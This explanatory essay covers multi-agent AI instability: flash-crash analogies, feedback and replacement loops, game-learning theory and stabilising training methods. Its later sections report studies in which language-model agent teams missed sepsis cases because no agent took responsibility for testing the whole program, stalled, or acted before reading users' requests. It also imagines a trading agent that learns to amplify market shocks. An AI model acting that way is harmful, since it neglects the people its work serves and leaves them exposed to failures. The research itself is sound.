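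The crash also shows that a group can do harm even when each member follows a reasonable rule, such as using stop-loss orders or keeping holdings small to protect itself. No program had to make an error, since the high-frequency traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the days before. Hammond and colleagues therefore understate their case when they write of errors that compound. Most of the programs involved would probably have passed checks on one agent at a time, and Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers still tested AI systems in isolation.

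Similar rules can also cause trouble outside markets. German regulations required small solar installations to switch off as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. As the number of installations grew, engineers realised that the installations might all switch off together and remove more power than the grid's reserves could replace. From 2012, grid operators reset hundreds of thousands of them to switch off at different frequencies.

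The 2010 crash spread from futures to shares because arbitrageurs connected the two markets. AI agents can also be linked less visibly, through a common supplier. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Hall told MPs that in a 2024 survey of AI in UK finance, the top three providers accounted for almost 75% of cloud services and about 45% of models. Two firms that never trade with each other may therefore fail at the same time if they share a supplier, but such a failure is a common shock and need not involve feedback.

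### Fixed rules and changing rules

The comparison is weakest on learning, because none of the main explanations of the 2010 crash involve it. The crash is evidence about the reaction loop. Of the five forms that Hammond and colleagues list, it illustrates feedback loops very well. It arguably also illustrates distributional shift, because rules that did no obvious harm on ordinary days did harm once buyers were scarce. It provides no evidence that learning agents cycle or become chaotic.

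Programs that learn can take part in a reaction loop just as programs with fixed rules can, since a program that updates its policy overnight follows a fixed rule all day. But learning may raise or lower the loop gain. Suppose the gain is 0.8, so that a $1 shock leads to a $5 fall. If the programs learn to sell 10% more after each drop, the gain rises to 0.88 and the fall to $8.33. If they learn to sell 10% less, the gain is 0.72 and the fall is $3.57. A program that lost money by selling late might learn to sell sooner next time, while one that bought near the bottom might learn to do so again.

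Hall describes a worse possibility with an imagined trading program called Flo, which bases its trades mostly on other traders' behaviour rather than on what an asset is worth. Training changes Flo as the other agents change how the market responds. If unstable markets offer the largest profits, Flo might learn to amplify any shock. This tendency could appear only when a shock arrived.

Flo is a clear example of the learning loop, but Hall does not use flash crashes to support it. He uses them when discussing Val, another imagined program, which trades on value, to illustrate how similar risk limits and stop-loss rules can make many programs sell together. This use of the comparison is narrower and sounder than most.

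The main danger from Val is the replacement loop. If programs like Val predict value better than people do, investors will move their money to them, human traders will leave, and the remaining traders will be more alike. As more money goes into the same opportunities, returns shrink and firms have to borrow more to maintain them. Ignoring interest, a fund that earns 1% on its positions can return 10% by holding assets worth ten times its capital. If competition halves what it earns on those positions, the fund needs assets worth twenty times its capital to return the same 10%. A 5% fall in prices would then wipe out all of its capital instead of half.

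Hall's precedent for this is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel laureates. Banks and other funds hired mathematicians to pursue similar strategies. The fund almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. Hall told MPs that the risk was far too great, although the fund's model had not become wrong. These events took about four years and involved people, so they are a better guide to the slow build-up of similarity than the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

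### What stopped the fall in 2010

Several features of the market helped to limit the damage in 2010. Some traders had a view of what shares were worth and were willing to buy when prices were far below it. Prices were public, so anyone could see that something was wrong. The futures exchange could stop trading. After the close, the stock exchanges cancelled the trades at the most absurd prices, so those sales never became final. AI agents in other settings may have only some of these protections:

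| | Someone who gains by pushing back | A shared public signal | Someone who can stop everyone | A way to undo the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Online pricing** | Customers can refuse to buy, but a program may ignore this | Yes, where sellers post their prices | The platform, on its own site | Refunds and cancelled orders |
| **Logistics** | An empty road attracts vans | Traffic maps, but not rivals' plans | Seldom, if several firms are involved | Lost hours stay lost |
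| **Power grids** | Reserve plants and batteries earn money by correcting imbalances | Frequency, which is nearly the same across a connected grid | Operators can disconnect users and plants | Restarting after a blackout can take hours or days |
| **Military use** | Nobody reliably | No, since each side hides what it knows | No | No |

Power grids are the most similar to markets in this respect, but pausing a grid would cause a blackout because its supply and demand must match at all times. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds without much harm.

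A flash war would resemble the events of 2010 in its mechanism but would lack the market's safeguards. Weapons that fire back under fixed rules would form a reaction loop, so the comparison holds even though no learning was involved in 2010. But war has no referee who can call a timeout, as Scharre points out, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. The two sides also can't test the loop in advance, because each keeps its rules secret. However, the scenario requires commanders to let machines fire without asking. Hammond and colleagues' example of current military use is AI that recommends actions to commanders, which leaves a person to slow the loop down.

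These protections can fail even in markets. In 2010, the public price exposed the anomaly, but many programs also used it as a signal to sell. Traders who think an asset is underpriced may not buy it either. Hall notes that a trader who expects more selling will sell an asset that is already cheap. Others may have borrowed so much that they run out of money before the price recovers.

### The case for less concern

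Sceptics have a good case, at least about the recent past. In October 2025, Hall told MPs that the Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from the AI that firms had already adopted. He described flash crashes as "not systemic" and asked the MPs to imagine the same thing on a much larger scale. He said his scenarios were, to some extent, a thought experiment. The 2010 crash is not evidence that a larger one would reverse as quickly, or that it would happen at all.

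AI traders were also less common than the warnings might suggest. In his 2024 speech, Hall cited a survey by the Dutch financial regulator that found firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly in simple forms such as linear regression. By June 2026, according to Breeden, trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she said this could change quickly.

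Official attention has grown since Hall's evidence. A parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected the accusation in Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). It said it was running simulations and that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, as Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings are about future behaviour, and greater official concern is only weak evidence that the risk has grown.

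Capable agents might also make markets steadier. Val would buy whatever was underpriced and sell whatever was overpriced, and in the simulations by Ross and colleagues, copies of one model kept prices close to value when their information was right. Hall accepts that AI may at first make markets more diverse and resilient. Programs could remain diverse if they used different data and settings and planned over different periods. Hall expects them to become more alike eventually, but he calls this an "intuition". He bases it partly on the idea that human traders differ because each can know and work out only so much. Programs that could all read everything would lose that source of variety.

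### Traders that people cannot read

Another objection is that the comparison is too reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) argues that AI agents differ in kind from earlier trading programs. It contrasts *asymmetric information* with *asymmetric understanding*. In the first, one party knows facts that the other doesn't, but both could describe those facts in the same terms. In the second, an AI agent acts on a rule that people cannot translate into their own concepts, while the agent can learn how people think and respond. The large selling program of 2010 did not create this second problem, since its rule can be stated in a single sentence.

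This could weaken one of the protections that worked in 2010. People could easily see that Accenture shares were worth more than one cent. If AI agents were selling for reasons nobody could interpret, and the price was less absurd, a human buyer might not be able to tell a malfunction from bad news and might stay away. Hall raises the same problem with a well-known experiment in which imperceptible changes to a photo of a panda made a neural network classify it, with high confidence, as a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might likewise turn a trading program from a buyer into a determined seller, and people would struggle to tell whether it had made an error or found something important.

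Written explanations may not help much, since an agent's stated reasoning can contradict its action, as happened with one of the GPT-3.5 forecasters. Still, people may be able to predict a decision they can't explain. By Brunnermeier's definition, people can't interpret the agent's rule "even in principle", though he also writes that explainability is not all-or-nothing. Hall points out that people predict one another by knowing how others tend to react, without being able to read their brains. Regulators could study AI traders' reactions in the same way. But the results may go out of date when the agents learn, so Hall wants testing to continue after deployment. The learning loop may therefore be a bigger obstacle to prediction than opacity.

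Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. His scenario is a reason to doubt that a future crash would end as the 2010 crash did, but it is not evidence that a crash is coming.

### What the comparison can support

The flash crash shows that programs with sensible fixed rules can cause a collapse within minutes, even in one of the world's largest and most closely regulated markets. This is enough to justify testing agents together before anyone relies on them. It is little evidence of how likely a collapse is elsewhere, because the loop gain, delays and safeguards may all differ. The crash can at most illustrate claims about agents that learn from one another, and the evidence for those claims has to come from theory and experiments.

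Anyone who applies the comparison to a new setting therefore needs to show how one agent's action changes what the others do, how much a disturbance grows each time it passes through the loop, and what would stop it. In Kohli's simulation of AI wealth managers, the main problem was that many agents reacted at once to the same market movement. Someone who reasoned only from the flash crash would have missed this because they would have been looking for a runaway loop.

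## Why a group of learners is harder to stabilise than one

A program that learns alone usually has one number to improve, such as its average error. When several programs learn together, each has its own number, and a step that improves one program's number can worsen another's. Most of the mathematical guarantees for a single learner depend on there being only one number, so they don't hold for a group.

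### No common downhill direction

Most modern agents learn by *gradient descent*. An agent's *loss* is a number that is lower when the agent does better, and the *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to its parameters would raise the loss fastest. The agent repeatedly moves its parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

When there is only one learner, every small enough gradient step lowers its loss, and if the loss rises without limit in all directions, the learner's parameters stay bounded. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) gives the usual guarantee that, under mild conditions, the learner converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the learning rate is below 2/K, where K is a limit on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move.

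A group of learners may have no shared quantity that falls at every step of learning. If their policies go round a cycle, such a quantity would have to be lower after a full lap than before it. But the policies are back where they started, so any quantity that depends only on them must have returned to its original value.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, trace the problem to how the agents' gradients respond to one another. Suppose Ash's program adjusts a single parameter x and Birch's adjusts a single parameter y. Each program computes the gradient of its own loss with respect to its own parameter. Four numbers describe how these gradients change when either program moves:

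| | Per unit change in x | Per unit change in y |
|---|---|---|
| **Change in Ash's gradient** | a | b |
| **Change in Birch's gradient** | c | d |

If both programs have the same loss, b equals c, by a standard result of calculus. If their losses differ, b and c can differ too. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore split the matrix into two parts that add up to the original:

symmetric part: a and d stay, and (b + c)/2 replaces both b and c

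antisymmetric part: 0 replaces a and d, (b − c)/2 replaces b, and −(b − c)/2 replaces c

The symmetric part behaves like descent on a single loss, while the antisymmetric part makes the agents rotate. In the xy example of matching pennies, the symmetric part is zero, so nothing pulls the agents towards the equilibrium.

Most games have both parts. Suppose Ash's loss is x²/2 + 10xy and Birch's is y²/2 − 10xy. Then a and d are 1, b is 10 and c is −10, and the equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If Birch's program stands still, Ash's settles at any learning rate below 2, and at a rate of 1 it reaches its best point in a single step. The same is true of Birch's program if Ash's stands still. If both learn at once with learning rate η, each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by

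(1 − η)² + (10η)²

This is below 1 only if η is below 2/101, or about 0.02. At a rate of 0.1, which is cautious for either program alone, the distance grows by about 35% per step. Even at the best possible rate, halving the distance takes about 139 steps. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rotation can force the learning rate so low that learning becomes impractically slow.

In a *potential game*, such as a team training on one shared reward, the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, and the agents' steps together amount to descent on one function. The steps still have to be small. The drivers choosing between two roads also share such a function, but their choices became chaotic when they responded too strongly.

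Conflict does not always cause rotation. If Ash's loss is x² + y² and Birch's is −(x² + y²), one's gain is exactly the other's loss, but neither program's gradient depends on what the other does, so their updates don't rotate. The split of the matrix at each point also doesn't carry over neatly to whole games. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) points out that games with continuous parameters don't separate as simply as games with a finite list of actions.

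### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems, each for a different class of learning rules, limit the prospects of finding a rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's behaviour and on its own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Independent learners are uncoupled, since Ash's program has no access to Birch's accounts. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that run in continuous time, involve no randomness and depend only on current play.

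Letting the players see one another's payoffs does not fully solve the problem. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) covers any rule without randomness or memory that turns the players' current mix of actions into their next one. It uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six sides. A rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the loop would have to shrink the set of all possible mixes, which has no hole, onto a loop around a hole without tearing the set. This is impossible, so some starting points must lead somewhere else.

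That game is *degenerate*, meaning its payoffs contain exact coincidences that a small random change would remove. But Milionis and colleagues also prove a version of their result for approximate equilibria, which holds for a range of nearby games. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, no rule of this kind converges in these games even to the set of outcomes where no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating. They calculate that this amount can be as high as about 0.09.

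The theorem also uses a demanding definition of convergence, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. Among other things, it requires a measure of progress that falls until the players reach equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria. Without that requirement, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and going straight to it works in every game, although someone has to find that equilibrium first.

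In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but the known general methods can take exponentially many steps to find it. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists, and the hardness result holds even for games with two players.

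The difficulty of computing equilibria limits learning because anyone could simulate all the learners on one computer. If the learners always reached equilibrium in a reasonable number of quick steps, the simulation would be a fast way to compute equilibria. Learners could still reach equilibrium after an extremely long time, or quickly in easier classes of games such as two-player zero-sum games.

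Biggar and colleagues make the stronger conjecture that no rule with quickly computable steps can reach equilibrium in every game, however many steps it takes, unless all PPAD problems are easy. In February 2026 they left this open and gave reasons why the usual proof methods are unlikely to settle it.

A further difficulty is that a game between neural networks may have no satisfactory resting point. Letcher constructs a game with two players and one parameter each. Near the centre, both players can lower their losses by moving away in any direction. Far from the centre, both losses rise steeply, which pushes the players back. The two gradients are never both zero in between. A sensible algorithm must therefore keep the players moving forever, unless their losses grow to infinity. This can't happen with a single learner, because a smooth loss that rises without limit in all directions always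 has a lowest point.

Adding a good resting point to the game may not help, because Letcher shows that the region from which learners reach it can be so small that they almost certainly miss it. In another example, a zero-sum game, a wide range of existing gradient methods never settle when the learning rate is suitably small, including several designed for games. These are purpose-built examples with very few parameters, and Letcher leaves open whether the same happens in the large games that matter in practice.

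### Ways round the theorems

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) shows that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one.

Under one rule of this type, a player repeats their action if it was a best response and every player, themselves included, made the same choice in each of the last two rounds. Otherwise, they choose at random. In the road game, Ash and Birch toss coins until each has taken the same road two days running and their roads are different. This takes ten days on average, and after that they never change roads.

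The rule is a blind search that stops when it succeeds, so it scales badly. With 20 agents, two actions each and a single equilibrium of this kind, the agents would need about a trillion rounds. Real agents would also have to know when they were playing a best response, and the payoffs would have to stay fixed throughout the search.

Another reply is to accept a weaker goal. In Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), each player switches to another action with a probability proportional to its regret for not having used that action in the past. The long-run record of play then approaches the set of *correlated equilibria*. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if a traffic light told each of them what to do, and nobody gains by disobeying. If the light sends Ash over the bridge and Birch to the ring road on half of all mornings,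 and swaps their routes on the others, both companies average 25 minutes.

Learners whose average regret goes to zero are only guaranteed to approach a larger set, the *coarse* correlated equilibria, a result that Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues describe as folklore in the field. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains on average by ignoring the recommended moves and always playing one fixed action. This condition is weak. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors are always told to make the same move, with each move chosen a third of the time. Any fixed move would also break even on average, so the condition holds. Yet a player told to play rock would know that the opponent was playing rock too, and could win every time with paper.

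In both cases, only the record of play settles. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in effectively all games, the regularised learning rules discussed earlier are not stable at any equilibrium where a player randomises, even though these rules have low regret.

### Why numbers matter

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, asked in *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* whether an ecosystem becomes steadier as it gains species. His model applies to any large group whose members affect one another at random. Each of n members, left alone, returns to its resting point at a rate of 1. A share C of all possible links between them exists, and the strengths of these links are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A large system of this type is almost certainly stable if

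σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is above 1.

Each member is influenced by about nC others. Their pushes have random signs and mostly cancel, like the orders of independent traders, so their combined size grows only as the square root of nC. The member's tendency to return to rest does not grow with the group, so when nC is large enough, the combined push exceeds it.

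If σ is 0.3 and a tenth of all possible links exist, the system loses stability at about 111 agents. The left-hand side is 0.95 at 100 agents and 1.06 at 125, even though no individual agent has changed and no link is stronger. Sanders and colleagues found a similar pattern in random games, where the threshold for settling rose roughly with the square root of the number of players.

Real groups may be more or less stable than May's model predicts. If each agent interacts with about ten others however large the group becomes, nC stays at 10, and with σ = 0.3 the system remains stable at any size. If each agent's influence shrinks as the group grows, as when many apps share the same traffic, adding agents may not destabilise the group. But if agents tend to push in the same direction, their effects add up instead of cancelling. With an average link strength of 0.2 instead of zero, the group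 would become unstable at about 50 agents.

The limit also depends on whether the two agents' effects on each other are correlated. The ecologists Stefano Allesina and Si Tang later showed that if this correlation is ρ, the left-hand side of May's condition is multiplied by 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.5, so that agents tend to affect each other in the same way, the limit drops from 111 agents to 49. With ρ = −0.5, so that one tends to encourage a partner who discourages it, the limit rises to 444.

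Such opposed effects make learners rotate, but rotation drives learners outwards only if they take discrete steps, and May's model adjusts continuously. The condition also applies only to small disturbances near a resting point. An unstable group may collapse, or it may end up in a mild cycle or at another resting point, and we can't tell from May's formula which of these will happen.

### Agents that do well alone

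Instability comes from the links between agents, so testing one agent at a time can miss it. Two experiments from late 2026 show a related problem with language models. Their agents act together but do not learn from one another in any lasting way, so the experiments are relevant to testing groups, not to learning dynamics.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team with one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one job, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The job tested which goal the agents would sacrifice, because the two were incompatible. Even the best possible program that caught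 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the others. A team's good result on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its result on another, even with the same model.

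Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder worked on one module, and agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. Across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and attempted a repair reduced the difference to 4 points. The link between these steps and the gap was weaker for the news recommender.

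Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This supports the explanation, although the study covers only Anthropic's models and used another language model to judge the agents' behaviour from transcripts.

The agents in that study had a common goal, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each agent served a different user, and the users competed for something scarce. The paper compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, in 77 scenarios with up to five models.

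In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget for overnight computing jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could send messages, and 7% as a team without messaging. Larger teams tended to stall. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. This stalling is almost the opposite of a runaway, and testing one agent with its own budget would not have revealed it.

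Delay in reading messages caused another failure. When assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases, but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of runs, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

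Separate agents can do better than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But each setting needed its own remedy, which the researchers found by watching whole groups.

### Who gains from faster learning

A single owner of all the agents could slow their adaptation. Separate owners have less reason to do so, because each gets the benefits of faster adaptation but suffers only part of the harm from instability.

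Suppose ten firms run trading programs and can retrain them monthly or daily. Daily retraining earns a firm an extra 3 units a week, but it makes prices less steady, which costs each of the ten firms 1 unit a week. Whatever the others do, a firm gains 2 units by switching to daily retraining. If all ten switch, each gains 3 and loses 10, so each is 7 units worse off. As the number of firms grows, each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. Customers and investors who own no program may also bear some of the damage.

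This is a replacement loop that speeds up the learning loop. Trading firms have already had a similar race to react faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), studied the brief gaps between the prices of E-minis and SPY that arbitrageurs exploit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit per gap hardly changed, so firms had to keep getting faster just to compete for the same profit.

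Faster adaptation does not always help even the firm that adopts it. In the road model with an even balance, once drivers respond strongly enough to overshoot, the road that was crowded yesterday is empty today. A driver who reacts more quickly to yesterday's jam then does worse, and would gain more from predicting what the other drivers will do. But a driver who reacts more slowly to steady the traffic still bears the whole burden of doing so and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

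All ten trading firms would be better off if they agreed to retrain monthly. But each would then gain 2 by breaking the agreement, and its rivals would find this hard to detect because they can see its trades but not how often it retrains.

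## Training methods that steady learning among agents

A developer who trains every agent in a group can share information among them during training, set all their learning rates and give them matching update rules. The developer therefore does not need an agreement like the one the ten trading firms would be tempted to break. Researchers designed most stabilising methods for developers with this control, though a few still help when only one agent uses them.

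### A critic that knows everyone's actions

Ash's average trip time over the bridge depends on Birch's policy. But on a morning when Birch's vans also use the bridge, the trip takes 40 minutes whatever that policy is. A learner that records the other agents' actions as well as its own is therefore learning a relationship between actions and trip time that stays fixed when the other agents' policies change.

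Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, built an algorithm called MADDPG on this idea. Each agent has an *actor*, a neural network that chooses actions from the agent's own observations, and a *critic*, a network that estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all agents. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and a buffer stores every agent's observations, actions and rewards.
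2. Each critic estimates the value of some joint actions from the buffer.
3. The algorithm moves each estimate towards the stored reward plus the discounted value of the next joint action, which recent copies of all the actors supply.
4. Each actor shifts its policy towards actions that its critic values more highly.

In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, the developer discards the critics after training and the agents act on their own observations. Old records stay valid because they include every agent's action, but later rewards still depend on everyone's current policies, so training needs recent versions of the actors. The agents can also keep adjusting to one another, because each one's best policy changes when the others' policies do.

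In one test by Lowe and colleagues, a "speaker" knew which of three landmarks was the target, and a "listener" had to go there. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target in 84.0% of trials with MADDPG and 32.0% with a version in which each agent learned independently. With four other independent methods, the success rate was between 13.6% and 24.8%. Under independent learning, the listener typically ignored the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks. MADDPG did equally well when each agent had to estimate the other's policy from its behaviour, although the critics still needed both agents' observations.

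Later work found that a shared critic matters less in some games than this test suggests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) compared PPO with and without global information in the critic and found nearly the same results on most of 23 StarCraft maps. Both versions won at least 98% of battles on the "corridor" map, where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' centralised version had won none. The design of the critic's input may explain the difference, since Yu and colleagues found that global information without details about the individual agent worked poorly on hard maps.

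The shared critic helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The maximum score is 25.

| Players | Average score with a shared critic | Average score with independent critics |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| **3** | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| **4** | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| **5** | 23.0 | 20.8 |

Yu and colleagues also found that the agents did worse when they trained too many times on the same batch of experience. Developers commonly train single agents with tens of passes over each batch, but five or ten worked best for several agents on difficult tasks. Tighter policy clipping than usual made learning slower but steadier. Yu and colleagues suspect that fewer passes and tighter clipping both help by limiting how much the agents' policies change at once. They tested only cooperative tasks, so these findings may not apply to competing agents.

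### When to trust old experience

In an earlier example, a partner switched from going left 80% of the time to 30%, and a buffer of 1,000 old plays misled the learner for more than 600 new plays. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues tested two corrections for this problem in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

One correction reweights old experience. With each record, the buffer stores the probability that the other agents' policies gave to their actions at the time. When a learner trains on the record, it weights it by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored probability. In the example, records in which the partner went left get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the rest get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average reward for L is then 0.8 × 0.375 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0 = 0.3, which is correct even though the learner has made no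 new plays.

With more partners, the weight is the product of their ratios. If five partners had all changed in this way, a record in which none of them went left would get a weight of about 525, and a few such records would dominate the training. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2, which limits this problem but makes the correction inexact.

The other correction tags each record with a *fingerprint* made up of the training round and the exploration rate at the time. The network receives the tag as an extra input, so it can learn different values for the same action at different stages of training instead of fitting one value to all the partners' past policies.

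Foerster and colleagues tested both methods on teams of three and five StarCraft soldiers, each with its own learner. Fingerprints greatly improved networks without memory, reweighting helped only slightly, and combining the two was no better than using fingerprints alone. Networks with memory benefited less, probably because they could already infer the stage of training from how randomly their teammates moved. Reweighting requires the other agents' exact action probabilities. Fingerprints require much less information, but they are informative only if the other agents' learning advances in step with the training round, and a rival's may not.

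More recently, *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) proposed a way to detect when a team should stop relying on its past experience, using only the team's total reward per episode. The detector averages the last eight totals, tracks how sharply this average changes, and raises an alarm when the latest ten changes look statistically different from earlier ones. It needs nothing from other agents, and a learner could use the alarm to decide when to raise its learning rate or clear its buffer.

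The detector's test used a speaker and a listener that trained with MADDPG. After 20,000 episodes, either the landmarks' colours or the target that earned the reward changed. The detector detected the change after about 250 to 260 episodes on average, and had raised about ten false alarms before it. A simpler version took only about 50 to 100 episodes but had already raised roughly 300 false alarms. The delay depended heavily on the settings. Averaging ten totals instead of eight increased it from 262 episodes to 1,100 for the colour change. Each result comes from only three runs, and the changes were in the task, not in another agent's policy. A partner whose policy drifts gradually might never trigger the alarm.

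### Uneven learning rates

Agents can also learn more steadily by changing how fast they learn. *Win or learn fast*, which Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso published in 2002, makes an agent learn slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. An agent is winning if its current policy earns more than a benchmark policy would. The benchmark is the equilibrium policy in the theory and the average of the agent's past policies in practice.

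In the xy version of matching pennies, Even is winning whenever xy is positive. Suppose both agents adjust continuously, and the loser's learning rate is always twice the winner's. The winner then moves only a short way before the loser's correction ends its advantage. Each quarter of a lap around the equilibrium multiplies the agents' distance from it by √½, so a full lap reduces the distance to a quarter of its starting value. With equal, constant rates, the distance would stay the same. With discrete steps at rates of 0.05 for the winner and 0.1 for the loser, a lap still reduces it to about 31%.

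In this game the method works even if only one agent uses it. If only Even varies its rate, each lap in continuous time halves the distance. But the general guarantee covers only games with two players and two actions each, and *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) lists the method among those that succeed in a restricted class of games.

Another option is to give the agents permanently different learning rates. In the previous section, Ash's loss was x²/2 + 10xy and Birch's was y²/2 − 10xy. With equal learning rates, halving their distance from equilibrium took about 139 steps at best. If Ash instead learns at a rate of 1 and Birch at 0.0025, and both parameters start at 1, they are within 0.001 of the equilibrium after 20 steps. Birch hardly moves while Ash adjusts, so Ash's environment is almost stationary, and Birch in effect learns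 against an Ash that has already adapted.

This arrangement requires agreement on which agent will learn slowly. If both learn at a rate of 1, their distance from equilibrium grows tenfold with every step. A developer can assign the roles, and Saberi Khomami and Vassileva point to rules from 2023 that use several timescales in cooperative teams. Rival companies, however, might each insist that their own agent be the fast one.

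### Looking ahead before moving

The plain updates in the xy game spiral outwards because each agent responds to where the other is and not to where it is going. The *extragradient* method corrects this with a trial step. Both agents work out where a plain update would take them:

trial x = x − ηy

trial y = y + ηx

They then go back to where they started and make the real update with the trial values:

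new x = x − η × (trial y) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

new y = y + η × (trial x) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

Squaring and adding shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴

This is below 1 for any learning rate between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, the distance halves in about 139 steps, the same number the plain updates take to double it. At η = 0.7, it halves in about five steps.

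Korpelevich proposed the extragradient method in 1976 and proved that it converges at a steady rate in bilinear zero-sum games, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). Its main drawback is that every step requires two gradient calculations. Optimistic gradient descent avoids the second calculation by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which treats the latest change in the gradient as a forecast of the next.

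*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (2019) explains both methods as approximations of the *proximal point* method, an ideal update in which each agent uses the gradient at the point where the step will end. In the xy game, the proximal point method divides the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η² at every step, whereas the plain update multiplies it by the same factor.

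This works only if both agents look ahead. If Even uses Odd's trial position but Odd makes plain updates, Odd's trial position is its next position. Even then responds to Odd's new x, exactly as if they took turns, and the two circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

### A pull towards a reference policy

*Regularisation* adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself. Their method repeats three steps:

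1. Change the rewards, so that an agent pays a penalty for using an action more often than its reference policy does. The opponent receives whatever the agent pays, which keeps the game zero-sum.
2. Let both agents learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies.

The penalty for action a is c × log(π(a)/ρ(a)), where π is the agent's policy, ρ is its reference policy and c sets the strength of the pull toward ρ. Adding the penalty creates a single quantity that falls throughout learning, which the original game lacks, so the agents are certain to settle in the modified game. The point where they settle is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, but in theory the sequence of these points converges to one.

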